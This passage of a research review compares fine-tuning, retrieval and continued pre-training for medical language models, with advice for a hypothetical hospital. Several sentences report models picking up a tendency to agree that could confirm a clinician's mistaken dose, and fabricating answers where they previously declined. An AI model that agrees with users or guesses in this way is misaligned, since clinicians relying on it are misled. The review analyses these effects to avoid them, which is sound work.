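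The 56.7% figure covers only three tasks, because in the other five a single note already filled most models' context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It also includes some losses caused by badly formatted answers. When the software forced each model to pick one of the offered letters, losses fell to 43.3% and wins rose to 33.3%.

Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same task, using LoRA and in a few cases QLoRA, which gave a more useful result for hospitals. On clinical notes, the general and medical models then tied in 68 of 75 comparisons. Both did well, even though five of the eight training sets had only 319 to 457 examples. This is good evidence that a few hundred labelled notes can be enough to train a model for a labelling task, and that starting from a medical model adds little. Small differences between the models could have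 gone undetected, since one of the test sets had only 105 questions. On exam-style questions, the medical models kept a small advantage after fine-tuning, averaging 1.6 percentage points.

The benefit is probably small in part because general models have already been trained on much of the same material. Jeong and colleagues point out that common pre-training datasets often include PubMed, the index of biomedical papers on which many medical models are further trained.

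Newer medical models show large gains on hospital data, but only over weak base models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR-Bench, a test built from 1,000 real hospital admissions. The model reads the patient's diagnoses and parts of the notes, then picks the missing medication or the right procedures from eight options. Some of the wrong options are drugs known to interact with the correct one.

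| Base model | Accuracy before medical training | Accuracy of the medical models built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 3.1 8B | 0.299 and 0.285 | 0.351 to 0.433 (nine models) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.404 | 0.321 to 0.410 (three models) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.371 | 0.269 (one model) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.436 | None tested |

All nine medical models built on Llama outperformed their base models, by 23% to 52% in relative terms. The training method used for both versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 improved Llama's accuracy by 31% and Qwen2.5's by 1.5%. The lowest Qwen score, 0.321, may be misleading because Ren and colleagues suspect a fault in that model's published weights.

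No medical model under 10 billion parameters beat the untuned Qwen3-8B, although the best came within 0.003. A hospital using Llama 3.1 8B would have gained as much by switching to Qwen3-8B as by choosing the best medical version of Llama. Ren and colleagues tested all the models with the same protocol. If its prompt worked poorly for the untuned Llama models, a better prompt would shrink the gains from medical fine-tuning.

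Exam scores would have predicted these results poorly. MedGemma, the medical model built on Gemma, scored 17% higher than its base model across eight existing benchmarks, most of them exam-style, but 27% lower on MR-Bench.

*M-QALM* (Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in older models. MedAlpaca, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, answered 48.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly, against 31.9% for the LLaMA model it was fine-tuned from. But Flan-T5, a general model trained to follow instructions, reached 51.8% with 3 billion parameters.

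The M-QALM team also used QLoRA to train models on its own collection of medical questions, and reports encouraging results that carried over to specialist areas missing from the training data. This suggests that QLoRA can improve performance on medical knowledge questions when there is enough data. The training set had about 197,000 multiple-choice questions and 47,000 questions with written answers, roughly 200 times as many examples as the invented hospital has.

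The medical results may not apply to law firms and banks. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on legal text improved the prediction of court judgments. General models' training data may also cover the specialised material that a law firm or bank uses less fully than it covers PubMed. The same controls apply in any field, so a firm considering a legal or financial model should test it against the base model it was built from, give each model the prompt that works best for it, and treat a small gap on a small test as a tie.

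### Teaching a model 178 guidelines

Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) give the most complete comparison of the options in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*. They tried to add the contents of all 178 of the Brazilian health ministry's clinical guidelines, which managers in the public health system must follow, to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general chat model with 14 billion parameters.

The guidelines came to about 5.4 million tokens after the team cut the longest ones short. Four other language models then rewrote each guideline many times, as paraphrases and as encyclopedia-style articles. For half of the guidelines, they also wrote questions and answers. This produced about 70 million tokens of synthetic text, on which the team continued pre-training all the model's weights.

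To test the model, the team had GPT-5.2 write ten statements about each guideline. Half were true, and the other half were copies with one detail changed, such as a dose or a monitoring interval. The team also asked the model 890 open questions, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer agreed with a reference answer.

Abonizio and colleagues divided the guidelines into two groups of 89. They used the 890 statements about one group for both training and testing. They used the statements about the other group only for testing, although continued pre-training included rewritten versions of those guidelines.

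They compared several ways of improving the model:

- **Fine-tuning:** GPT-5.2 read the relevant guideline and wrote a reasoned verdict on each of the 890 training statements. The model then trained on these 890 pairs.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model made 16 attempts at each of the same statements, and training rewarded correct verdicts that came with at least 50 words of reasoning.
- **Retrieval:** a search added ten passages of up to 2,000 characters to the prompt. The retrieval rows below use a search that matches passages to the question by meaning.

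The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Trained" refers to the 89 guidelines whose statements the team used for training, and "other" to the remaining 89.

| Method | True/false, trained | True/false, other | Open questions, trained | Open questions, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 61.1 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 890 pairs | 74.0 | 62.1 | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 64.2 | 31.5 | 29.4 |
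| Continued pre-training | 70.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| Continued pre-training, then fine-tuning | 87.0 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| Continued pre-training, then reinforcement learning | 90.4 | 83.9 | 88.8 | 85.4 |
| Untuned model with retrieval | 86.5 | 87.9 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Continued pre-training, with retrieval | 74.0 | 71.1 | 92.1 | 94.8 |
| Continued pre-training, then reinforcement learning, with retrieval | 94.2 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 93.3 |

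The fine-tuning result matters most for a hospital with 1,000 examples. Training on 890 pairs raised true/false accuracy from 61.1% to 74.0% on the guidelines used in training, but only from 59.4% to 62.1% on the others, a gain of 24 correct verdicts out of 890. The 74.0% was measured on the same statements the model had trained on, and the model still got about a quarter of them wrong. Answers to open questions hardly improved in either group, so the model had learned some of the verdicts in its training set but very little of the guidelines' content.

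Continued pre-training did add facts, raising accuracy on open questions about the other guidelines from 27.9% to 86.3%. With rewrites from only one of the four language models, accuracy was 66.3%, but that version also had a quarter as many documents, so the lower score reflects less text, less variety, or both. The training changed all 14 billion weights on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, so a hospital with one 24 GB graphics card could not repeat it.

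The hospital could, however, copy the retrieval set-up. With retrieval, the untuned model scored 87.9% on true/false statements and 86.7% on open questions about the other guidelines. The best trained model without retrieval scored 83.9% and 85.4%. The difference on open questions is about six answers and could be chance, but the retrieval set-up required no training. Based on the ratio of characters to tokens in these guidelines, the ten retrieved passages total about 6,500 tokens per question.

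Retrieval depends heavily on the search method. When the search matched words instead of meaning, the untuned model did slightly better on true/false statements, at 90.0%, but fell from 86.7% to 58.2% on open questions. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that word matching works well for checking exact doses and intervals, while open questions need passages that may be worded differently from the question.

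Training also affected how well the model used the retrieved passages. With retrieval, continued pre-training lowered true/false accuracy on the other guidelines from 87.9% to 71.1%. The paper suggests that the model was partly relying on what it had learned in training over the retrieved evidence. Reinforcement learning reversed the drop and raised accuracy to 94.0%. Continued pre-training improved the model's answers to open questions when it used retrieval, so the drop was specific to judging whether statements were true.

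Part of the problem may have been a tendency to agree, which could lead a model to confirm a clinician's mistaken dose. Half of the statements were true. The untuned model called 49.9% of all the statements true, compared with 58.9% after continued pre-training and 53.0% after reinforcement learning.

The best of the trained models also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model of early 2026, by about five points on both tests. This comparison favoured the Brazilian model because Gemini answered without the guidelines. All the results measure recall of guidelines rather than work with patients. Language models also wrote the true/false statements and graded the open answers.

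The same study measured what the model lost during continued pre-training. It used five other tests: three sets of health questions, a university admissions exam and a test of following instructions. The table compares training all the weights, training a LoRA adapter, and training all the weights on an equal mix of guideline text and general web text.

| Continued pre-training | Open questions on other guidelines | Average of the five other tests | Following instructions |
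|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| One generator, all weights | 66.3 | 66.9 | 75.8 |
| One generator, LoRA | 65.2 | 62.8 | 68.6 |
| One generator, all weights, mixed text | 65.6 | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| Four generators, all weights | 86.3 | 64.1 | 69.3 |
| Four generators, LoRA | 77.1 | 61.1 | 65.6 |
| Four generators, all weights, mixed text | 80.0 | 64.3 | 69.3 |

With more training text, the models learned more of the guidelines but also forgot more of what they knew before. Instruction following suffered most, falling by 10 points when the team trained all the weights on text from four generators. LoRA learned less than full training and forgot more, which contradicts some earlier research on LoRA. Mixing in general text helped a little when there was less guideline text and hardly at all when there was more.

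These losses show that a model can forget even when it is trained with a LoRA adapter. They came from training on millions of tokens of running text, so they do not predict how much a model would forget after training on 1,000 short answers.

### Studies with about a thousand examples

Studies that used QLoRA on datasets the size of the hospital's had mixed results, and most have weak comparisons. In an early negative example, *Dynamic Question-Answering of Clinical Documents using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Elgedawy, Danciu and colleagues trained Wizard Vicuna 7B on 1,250 question-and-answer pairs from MIMIC, a database of American intensive care records, and described the results as "notably suboptimal". When they asked whether a patient had one symptom or another, the tuned model produced new questions about other patients.

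Elgedawy and colleagues concluded that retrieval was better for their purpose and suggested that 1,250 records may have been too few for fine-tuning. Their evidence isn't enough to establish either point. They show sample answers from the tuned model but give no score. The retrieval system used a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, and they tested it on about five questions at a time. The tuned model also replied to a question with more questions, which looks like it hadn't learned the format of an answer. A mistake in preparing the training examples could have caused this.

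Haveri and Liga's *Adaptive Behavioral Alignment of RAG-Based Health Coaching Agent Through Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a better outcome for a nutrition and wellbeing coach. Both versions of the system used retrieval, and only the model that wrote the answers differed. One version used an unmodified Llama 3 8B. The other added a QLoRA adapter trained on about 1,000 synthetic pairs, in which a language model had rewritten the answers in a warm, structured style with safety disclaimers. The examples also taught the model to refuse requests for a diagnosis.

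GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to 380 questions on scales from 0 to 1. Faithfulness, which measures how far the retrieved passages support an answer, rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Answer relevancy, which measures how directly an answer addresses the question, fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Haveri and Liga attribute much of the fall to refusals. The tuned model more often declined questions about possible strokes or other emergencies, and the scoring treated these refusals as irrelevant. Some of the fall may therefore reflect safer behaviour, but we cannot tell how much from the average.

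The 0.05 gain in faithfulness may be noise. The retrieved passages should have been identical in both versions, yet their scores in the same grading rose by 0.03 and 0.08.

Six people also rated answers to 38 of the questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Four were master's or doctoral students and the other two had a basic understanding of language models; the paper does not describe any as clinicians. The average rating rose from 4.46 to 5 for faithfulness, from 3.72 to 4.56 for helpfulness and from 4.12 to 4.53 for safety.

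These ratings also have problems. Haveri and Liga re-explained the helpfulness scale after the first round because some raters had marked down honest statements that the sources contained no answer. They also say they revised the tuned model repeatedly until it stopped making unsupported claims, so its perfect score may not hold on new questions. Because both versions used the same prompt, the study cannot show whether an instruction to write warmly, add disclaimers and refuse diagnoses would have worked as well as training.

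In another experiment, Haveri and Liga added invented facts about "Blue Bananas of Albania" to the document store. The tuned model rejected the facts when they were written in informal prose but accepted them when they were formatted as a medical abstract. Haveri and Liga think the model learned in training to treat a formal style as a sign of reliability. They did not report how the untuned model responded, so it may have had this tendency before tuning. Either way, such a model could ignore a correct but informal note and follow an outdated protocol because it looks official.

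### Larger datasets with clinical raters

Two studies with better-qualified raters used much more data. For *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhang and Li (2026) collected outpatient records of 20,619 patients from a hospital in Chengdu, China. They used LoRA to train three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 80% of them. The models suggested medications, laboratory tests and follow-up. Five endocrinologists rated 300 recommendations without knowing which model had produced them.

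The ratings improved considerably after training. GLM4-9B, which then had the highest overall ratings, rose from 2.96 to 4.48 out of 5 for medication accuracy and from 3.44 to 4.78 for usefulness. At least one endocrinologist still judged 32 of the 300 recommendations potentially risky, for example because they escalated treatment too far.

Much of the improvement could come from format. In the example given by He and colleagues, the untuned model wrote a general essay about managing diabetes, while the tuned model listed tests and doses in the hospital's style. The endocrinologists would have seen that difference even if the models' names were hidden. Adding a few example orders to the untuned models' prompts might have closed much of the gap, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

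A more serious concern in the same example is that the tuned model recommended the exact insulin product and dose in the patient's real prescription, 11 units once a day, although the printed input mentions neither insulin nor a dose. The match could come from retrieved hospital records, or from an earlier visit by the same patient in the training data. If it came from the training data, the high ratings would overstate how well the model works for patients who are not in that data. The model also omitted the patient's atorvastatin, although the input listed high blood lipids.

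The other study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025), used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B to summarise patient records. The training set had 20,883 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. Two clinicians compared 104 of the model's summaries with the original records and found 97 of the summaries clinically consistent.

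That is a good result for the tuned model, but it is not evidence that tuning helped, because the clinicians did not rate summaries from the untuned one. The training details add to the doubt about a gain. The run lasted 1,200 steps of eight summaries each, so it covered at most 9,600 summaries, less than half the training set. The reported loss was 1.60 at step 200 and 1.82 at the end. Loss varies from step to step, but these figures don't show that the model was still improving. The untuned model might have written summaries that were nearly as accurate.

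Jeong and colleagues' result on labelling tasks is therefore the strongest evidence for small-scale fine-tuning. The evidence from Chengdu and the health coach that fine-tuning helps with format is plausible, but neither study compares the fine-tuned model with a well-prompted one. No study here shows convincingly that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples makes a model more faithful to a supplied text.

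### What the invented hospital should do

The hospital's staff mostly ask about a single discharge summary, which is already in the prompt, so the model rarely needs new facts to say which anticoagulant a patient went home on. It needs to find the drug, give it in the hospital's format, and say when the summary does not contain the answer. If it fails at any of these, prompting or fine-tuning might fix the problem.

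The 1,000 answers are useful whichever method the hospital chooses. It could set aside 200 for choosing prompts and another 200 for a final comparison, leaving 600 for training. With the first 200, it can compare several recent general chat models of about 8 billion parameters, trying different prompt layouts and examples for each. It can also include a medical model, but it has no reason to prefer one in advance.

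A pharmacist might ask something the summary doesn't cover, such as whether the apixaban dose suits the patient's kidney function. The answer depends on the hospital's current protocol, so the hospital should handle such questions with retrieval. The Brazilian results suggest that training on 600 or even 1,000 answers would teach the model little of the protocol, and any rule it did learn could go out of date.

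If the best prompt still leaves many errors in format or labelling, a QLoRA run on the 600 answers is worth trying. Some of those answers should be based on summaries that lack the requested information, so that the training data includes replies such as "the summary does not give a duration". The hospital should then compare the tuned model with the untuned model using the best prompt on the final 200 questions, giving both the same summaries and retrieved passages.

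Staff should also check whether the tuned model still follows the retrieved documents. They can change a dose in a test copy of the protocol and see whether the answer changes with it. If the tuned model keeps giving the old dose, it is unsafe to use with retrieval, even if it scores better on the other questions.

Suppose the untuned model answers 170 of the 200 questions correctly and the tuned model answers 174. A gap of four answers could easily be luck. The hospital would do better to keep the untuned model, since it can then revise the instructions or move to a newer model without training again. If the scores were 140 and 174, the case for fine-tuning would be strong.

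## Choosing examples: unfamiliar facts and hallucination

If the hospital decides to fine-tune, it should first check its 1,000 answers for details that the model can neither find in the discharge summary nor recall from pre-training. Some answers probably contain such details, and learning them can make a model wrong about facts it previously got right.

### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

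Gekhman and colleagues tested this effect under controlled conditions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They took short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S answered each one correctly before fine-tuning.

One wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact, because a different prompt might get the right answer. The team therefore asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. With each set, the model answered once by always choosing the most probable token and 16 times by choosing tokens with some randomness. The team used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort each fact into one of four categories.

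| Category | Most probable answers | Randomised answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
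| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The unknown category seems to be accurate, since the model got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, whatever the team trained it on.

### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size, in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training.

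The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set barely changed test accuracy. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the training set, and its test accuracy had fallen, with larger falls when the set contained more unknown facts.

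A straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the whole training set. If the set is half known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from training, though by less than half as much.

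These averages understate how much the model can forget, because they include many questions it could never answer. On the highly known test questions, the model scored 98.4% after 50 epochs of training on highly known facts, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs on unknown facts alone.

Training only on highly known facts was not ideal either. At peak performance, a model trained on maybe-known facts scored 43.6% overall, against 40.5% for one trained on highly known facts, and it did equally well on the highly known test questions. A hospital that kept only highly known facts would lose some of its most useful training examples.

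Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing each unknown answer with "I don't know". When half the examples were unknown to the model, training on the original answers gave an accuracy of 43.0% at the peak, which fell to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the replacements, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and that figure didn't fall with longer training. But it answered only 59% of the questions at the peak, so it gave fewer correct answers overall (about 36% of all questions), though also fewer wrong ones.

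### Separating the task from the facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of learning how to answer from the effect of learning new facts. They trained models on 8,000 facts the models already knew well and 8,000 they didn't know, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is written in. To measure how much training damaged existing knowledge, they held out a third set of facts the models knew well and counted each wrong answer on this set as a hallucination.

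Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the team's three models, reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts within two epochs, as it picked up the answer format. Its accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points while it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall like this when the team trained the model on the known facts alone.

| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
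|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.946 | 0.780 |
| All weights, known facts only | None in the data | 0.958 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 0.941 | 0.782 |
| Attention layers only | 0.010 | 0.931 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | About 0.95 | 0.814 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.948 | 0.834 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 0.934 | 0.908 |

Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. When the team trained only the attention layers, the model learned the task, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, but it learned almost none of the new facts. That seems to be why it retained the facts it already knew. When the team trained other subsets of the weights, the model again generally lost more accuracy on the held-out facts when it learned more new ones.

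It is unclear whether this works in a model of the size the hospital would use. Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention weights was not enough in their models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and that they got the same protection only by training a single attention matrix per layer. They report no scores for this comparison, and in their smaller model, training all the attention weights worked at least as well as training any single matrix.

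The damage itself did appear in the larger models. Ordinary training left Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 85% to 86% accuracy on the held-out facts, compared with 95% to 97% after training on known facts only. Accuracy fell more on facts that the models recalled less reliably. Llama's accuracy on maybe-known facts dropped from about 63% to 45%.

The LoRA rows matter most for anyone using QLoRA. Even with a small adapter, the model learned about 95% of the new facts at both ranks and kept only 3 to 5 points more of the old knowledge than it did with ordinary training. The team tested LoRA on a single 1.5-billion-parameter model and did not test QLoRA. But storing the base model in 4 bits does not shrink the adapter, so a QLoRA adapter should be able to learn new facts just as easily.

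### Learning new facts with less damage

Self-distillation is a way to keep the old answers while still learning the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy called the teacher. They then trained on all 16,000 facts with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta)$$

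$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M(y)|}\sum_{j\in M(y)}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{\text{teacher}}_{j}}{\tau}\right)\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{\theta}_{j}}{\tau}\right)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss. In the second, *z*ⱼ contains a model's scores for every possible token at position *j*, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. *M*(*y*) is the set of non-padding token positions, and the expectation averages over the training examples. The constant λ, here 1, sets the weight of the penalty. The temperature τ, here 0.5, sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

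The penalty discourages the model from changing its predictions more than the new facts require. In a related experiment, it worked just as well when the team applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but had no effect when they applied it to 76 random tokens. So the protection comes from preserving the ranking of plausible answers. Penalizing changes to the weights helped much less.

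The method also seemed to help on ordinary training data. The team fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and tested it on 229 facts. Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.5% with ordinary training and rose to 85.2% with self-distillation. The drop is only six facts, which is weak evidence that ordinary training did harm. The 13-fact gap between the two methods is stronger evidence that self-distillation works better.

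Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a simpler remedy in finishing training on facts the model already knows. They trained models on unknown facts, then on known ones, which were up to 20% of the data. Accuracy on other known facts came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well, and putting known facts last was considerably better even when they made up only 5% of the data.

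Both remedies come from experiments that trained all the weights, and neither has been shown to work with QLoRA. They are also most useful to someone who needs the model to learn new facts. The hospital mostly doesn't, so it can avoid the problem by removing facts the model doesn't know from its training answers.

### Why the old facts suffer

There are three main explanations for the damage. The first is that the model may learn to guess, because every training example rewards giving an answer, even when the model has no basis for one. The second is that the model has limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. The third is that learning about one thing interferes with what the model has stored about similar things.

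Kaplan and colleagues designed a test to tell these apart. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise identical, and the model learned every new fact in both cases.

A million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million random identifiers lowered it by about 4. If imitated guessing caused the damage, both kinds of name should have been equally harmful. If the model was running out of room, the harm should have depended on the number of facts, which was the same in both cases. With 10,000 facts, accuracy dropped by 10.3 points for fully name-like places, 7.2 when a random piece replaced one piece of the name, 3.8 when random pieces replaced two, and 2.1 for random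 identifiers.

This is what interference predicts. The team explains it with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has a vector *k* and each answer a vector *u*. Learning a new fact *j* changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

$$\delta_y=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\;\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), *a*ⱼ is the new fact's answer, and *ū*ⱼ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets are dot products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the similarity between the two subjects. Because "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar vectors, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. After enough such updates, Greece scores higher than Italy. The formula also suggests why maybe-known facts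 are forgotten first, since their correct answers start with a smaller lead.

Similar names explain only part of the effect. Dang and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, and varied how closely the test tasks resembled the training task in wording and in meaning. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points when the wording was similar, but by only 6 to 7 points when it was different, even when the meaning was the same. The models' attention to the person's name also fell after they learned unknown facts, so they may have relied more on the surrounding words. A test of this idea gave a mixed result. Holding the attention layers' outputs steady reduced the hallucinations, but on some test sets attention to the names fell even further.

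Dang and colleagues found that the mix of known and unknown facts within each kind of question matters too. They trained on four attributes of each person, such as birth year and university. When they replaced some of the universities with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy fell gradually. When they removed the rest, leaving only unknown universities in the training data, even a small number greatly reduced accuracy.

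This suggests that the hospital should look at each kind of question separately. Suppose only 30 of its 1,000 answers give the duration of a treatment, and none of those durations appear in the summaries. The share of unknown facts would be 3%, but everything the model learned about durations would come from answers it could not work out.

### How many facts fit in an adapter

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev et al., 2025) measured how many new facts a very small adapter could hold. The researchers trained a rank-1 adapter on only the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using between 1 and 3,000 facts the model did not already know, for ten epochs. They checked for side effects with MMLU, the multiple-choice test that the QLoRA paper also used.

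| Unknown facts in training | Share recalled afterwards | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.677 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.615 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.663 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.649 |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.579 |

Even at rank 1, the adapter could store nearly all of the 3,000 facts. Training on 500 facts lowered the MMLU score by about 3 points, and training on 3,000 lowered it by almost 10.

The dip at ten facts shows that a tiny dataset can also do damage. In that run, the model began to give the same few answers to many different questions, and named the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. The high learning rate probably contributed, so a lower one might cause less harm at every dataset size.

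Training also made the model less likely to say that it didn't know. The original model declined to answer 3,189 of about 21,000 questions, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on a single new fact, it declined only 758. After training on ten or more, it declined at most five in the runs for which the team reports the number. Interference may explain why a model forgets where Milan is, but here the model seems to have learned to guess by imitation, because every training example had shown a direct answer.

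Mixing known facts into the training data did not reliably help here. With ten known facts added for each of the 3,000 unknown ones, the adapter recalled only 48% of the unknown facts, and the MMLU score fell slightly further, to 0.554. Pletenev and colleagues mixed the known facts in throughout, whereas Dang and colleagues added them at the end, which might account for some of the difference.

Larger adapters can store more facts. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to memorise invented phone numbers and deliberately false facts, using adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024. At each rank, recall stayed high up to a certain amount of data and then dropped sharply. A higher rank raised that limit, but less than in proportion to the added weights. Adapters stored the most per weight at low ranks, around 4.

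Back and colleagues also found that adapters on the feed-forward layers stored more than adapters on the attention layers in every setting they tried, which fits Kaplan's result. The hospital could adapt only the attention layers so that the model learns the format and not the facts, but the model might then learn the task less well. The QLoRA team needed adapters on every linear layer to match full fine-tuning in a 7-billion-parameter model.

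A rank-16 adapter on every layer of the hospital's model has far more weights than Pletenev's adapter. If 200 of the training answers contain a duration that the model could not have inferred, the adapter has more than enough capacity to memorise them all. Lowering the rank therefore offers little protection at this scale, and the hospital has to rely on its choice of training examples.

### Rewriting answers to fit what the model knows

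Deleting every example that contains an unknown fact would waste a lot of the clinicians' work, since a long answer might have one unknown detail among ten known ones. Becker and colleagues instead remove only the unknown details. Their method, Recall Rewrite, takes each training answer through four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and sets aside those that need no outside knowledge, including anything already stated in the prompt.
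2. For each remaining claim, it writes five differently worded questions that make sense on their own.
3. The base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
4. A language model rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

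The team applied this to 3,468 general questions and answers, and kept 79% of the claims that required knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the result, then asked it to describe 500 varied subjects and write 500 biographies. They used automatic fact-checking to measure the share of claims supported by reference sources.

| Training answers | Claims supported, varied subjects | Refusals | Claims supported, biographies | Refusals |
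|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Written by the base model itself | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Claims with low probability removed | 81.2% | 0 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 |

With Recall Rewrite, the model made the fewest false claims but refused to write half of the biographies. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, while the number of unsupported ones, calculated from the percentages, fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. That is a good trade if false statements do serious harm. Some of the improvement in the percentages comes from the refusals, because the people the model did not write about were mostly those on whom ordinary training had produced false claims.

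Training on the base model's own answers did not help, because those answers include mistakes that training then reinforces. Removing claims to which the base model gave a low probability takes fewer resources. It produced a smaller improvement but caused almost no refusals.

To check that unknown claims were the cause, Becker and colleagues built three versions of the training data with the same questions and the same number of refusals. When the training answers contained only known claims, 51.8% of the claims in the resulting biographies were supported. This fell to 39.5% with equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and to 39.1% with only unknown claims. In this test, a half-unknown mix did about as much harm as entirely unknown claims. The answers with only known claims were also somewhat longer, which the team did not control for, but length alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of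 12 points.

### How far this carries to medicine

In most of these experiments, the model had to answer short factual questions without a document to read. The hospital's model will usually be given the discharge summary, and there is no reason to expect that learning to copy a drug name from it would cause the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

The risk comes from details that the summary does not contain, such as the "six months" of apixaban. The clinician may remember the patient or be following the ward's usual practice, but the model can only memorise the answer or guess. A model rewarded for such guesses will probably make more of them, even when the summary is in the prompt. The experiments above do not test this directly. The nearest evidence is earlier work that Becker and colleagues cite, in which a model became more faithful to retrieved text after unfaithful answers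 were removed from its training data.

Medical facts may also be less secure in a small model than facts about well-known places and books. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on licensing-exam questions from MedQA without the answer options. The model answered each question five times, with different worked examples each time. It was wrong all five times on 67% of the questions and right all five times on fewer than 2%. On school-level science questions, the figures were 14% and 41%. An 8-billion-parameter model would do better, and exam questions are harder than most questions hospital staff would ask. Still, many medical facts in such a model are probably in the "maybe known" category, which suffered most in Kaplan's tests.

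The same study trained the model to add an "I don't know" marker when it lacked the fact. On MedQA, 91% of the marked answers were wrong, but so were about 81% of all its answers. The reported rates imply that roughly half of the wrong answers had no marker, so a clinician could not treat an unmarked answer as safe.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* (2025) compared general models with models specialised for medicine, and found that the general models gave answers free of hallucinations more often. This is a reason not to assume that a medical model is safer. It cannot show that medical fine-tuning causes hallucinations, because the general group included large commercial systems, while the medical models were mostly smaller and built on older or weaker base models. Any of those differences could explain the gap. Isolating the effect of medical training would require running the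 same hallucination tests on each medical model and its own base model, as Jeong and colleagues did for accuracy.

The case for removing unsupported details from clinical training answers is therefore based on a well-tested mechanism, but there is very little direct clinical evidence for it. Still, removing these details takes little effort and improves the answers even if it doesn't reduce hallucination.

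### Checking the hospital's 1,000 answers

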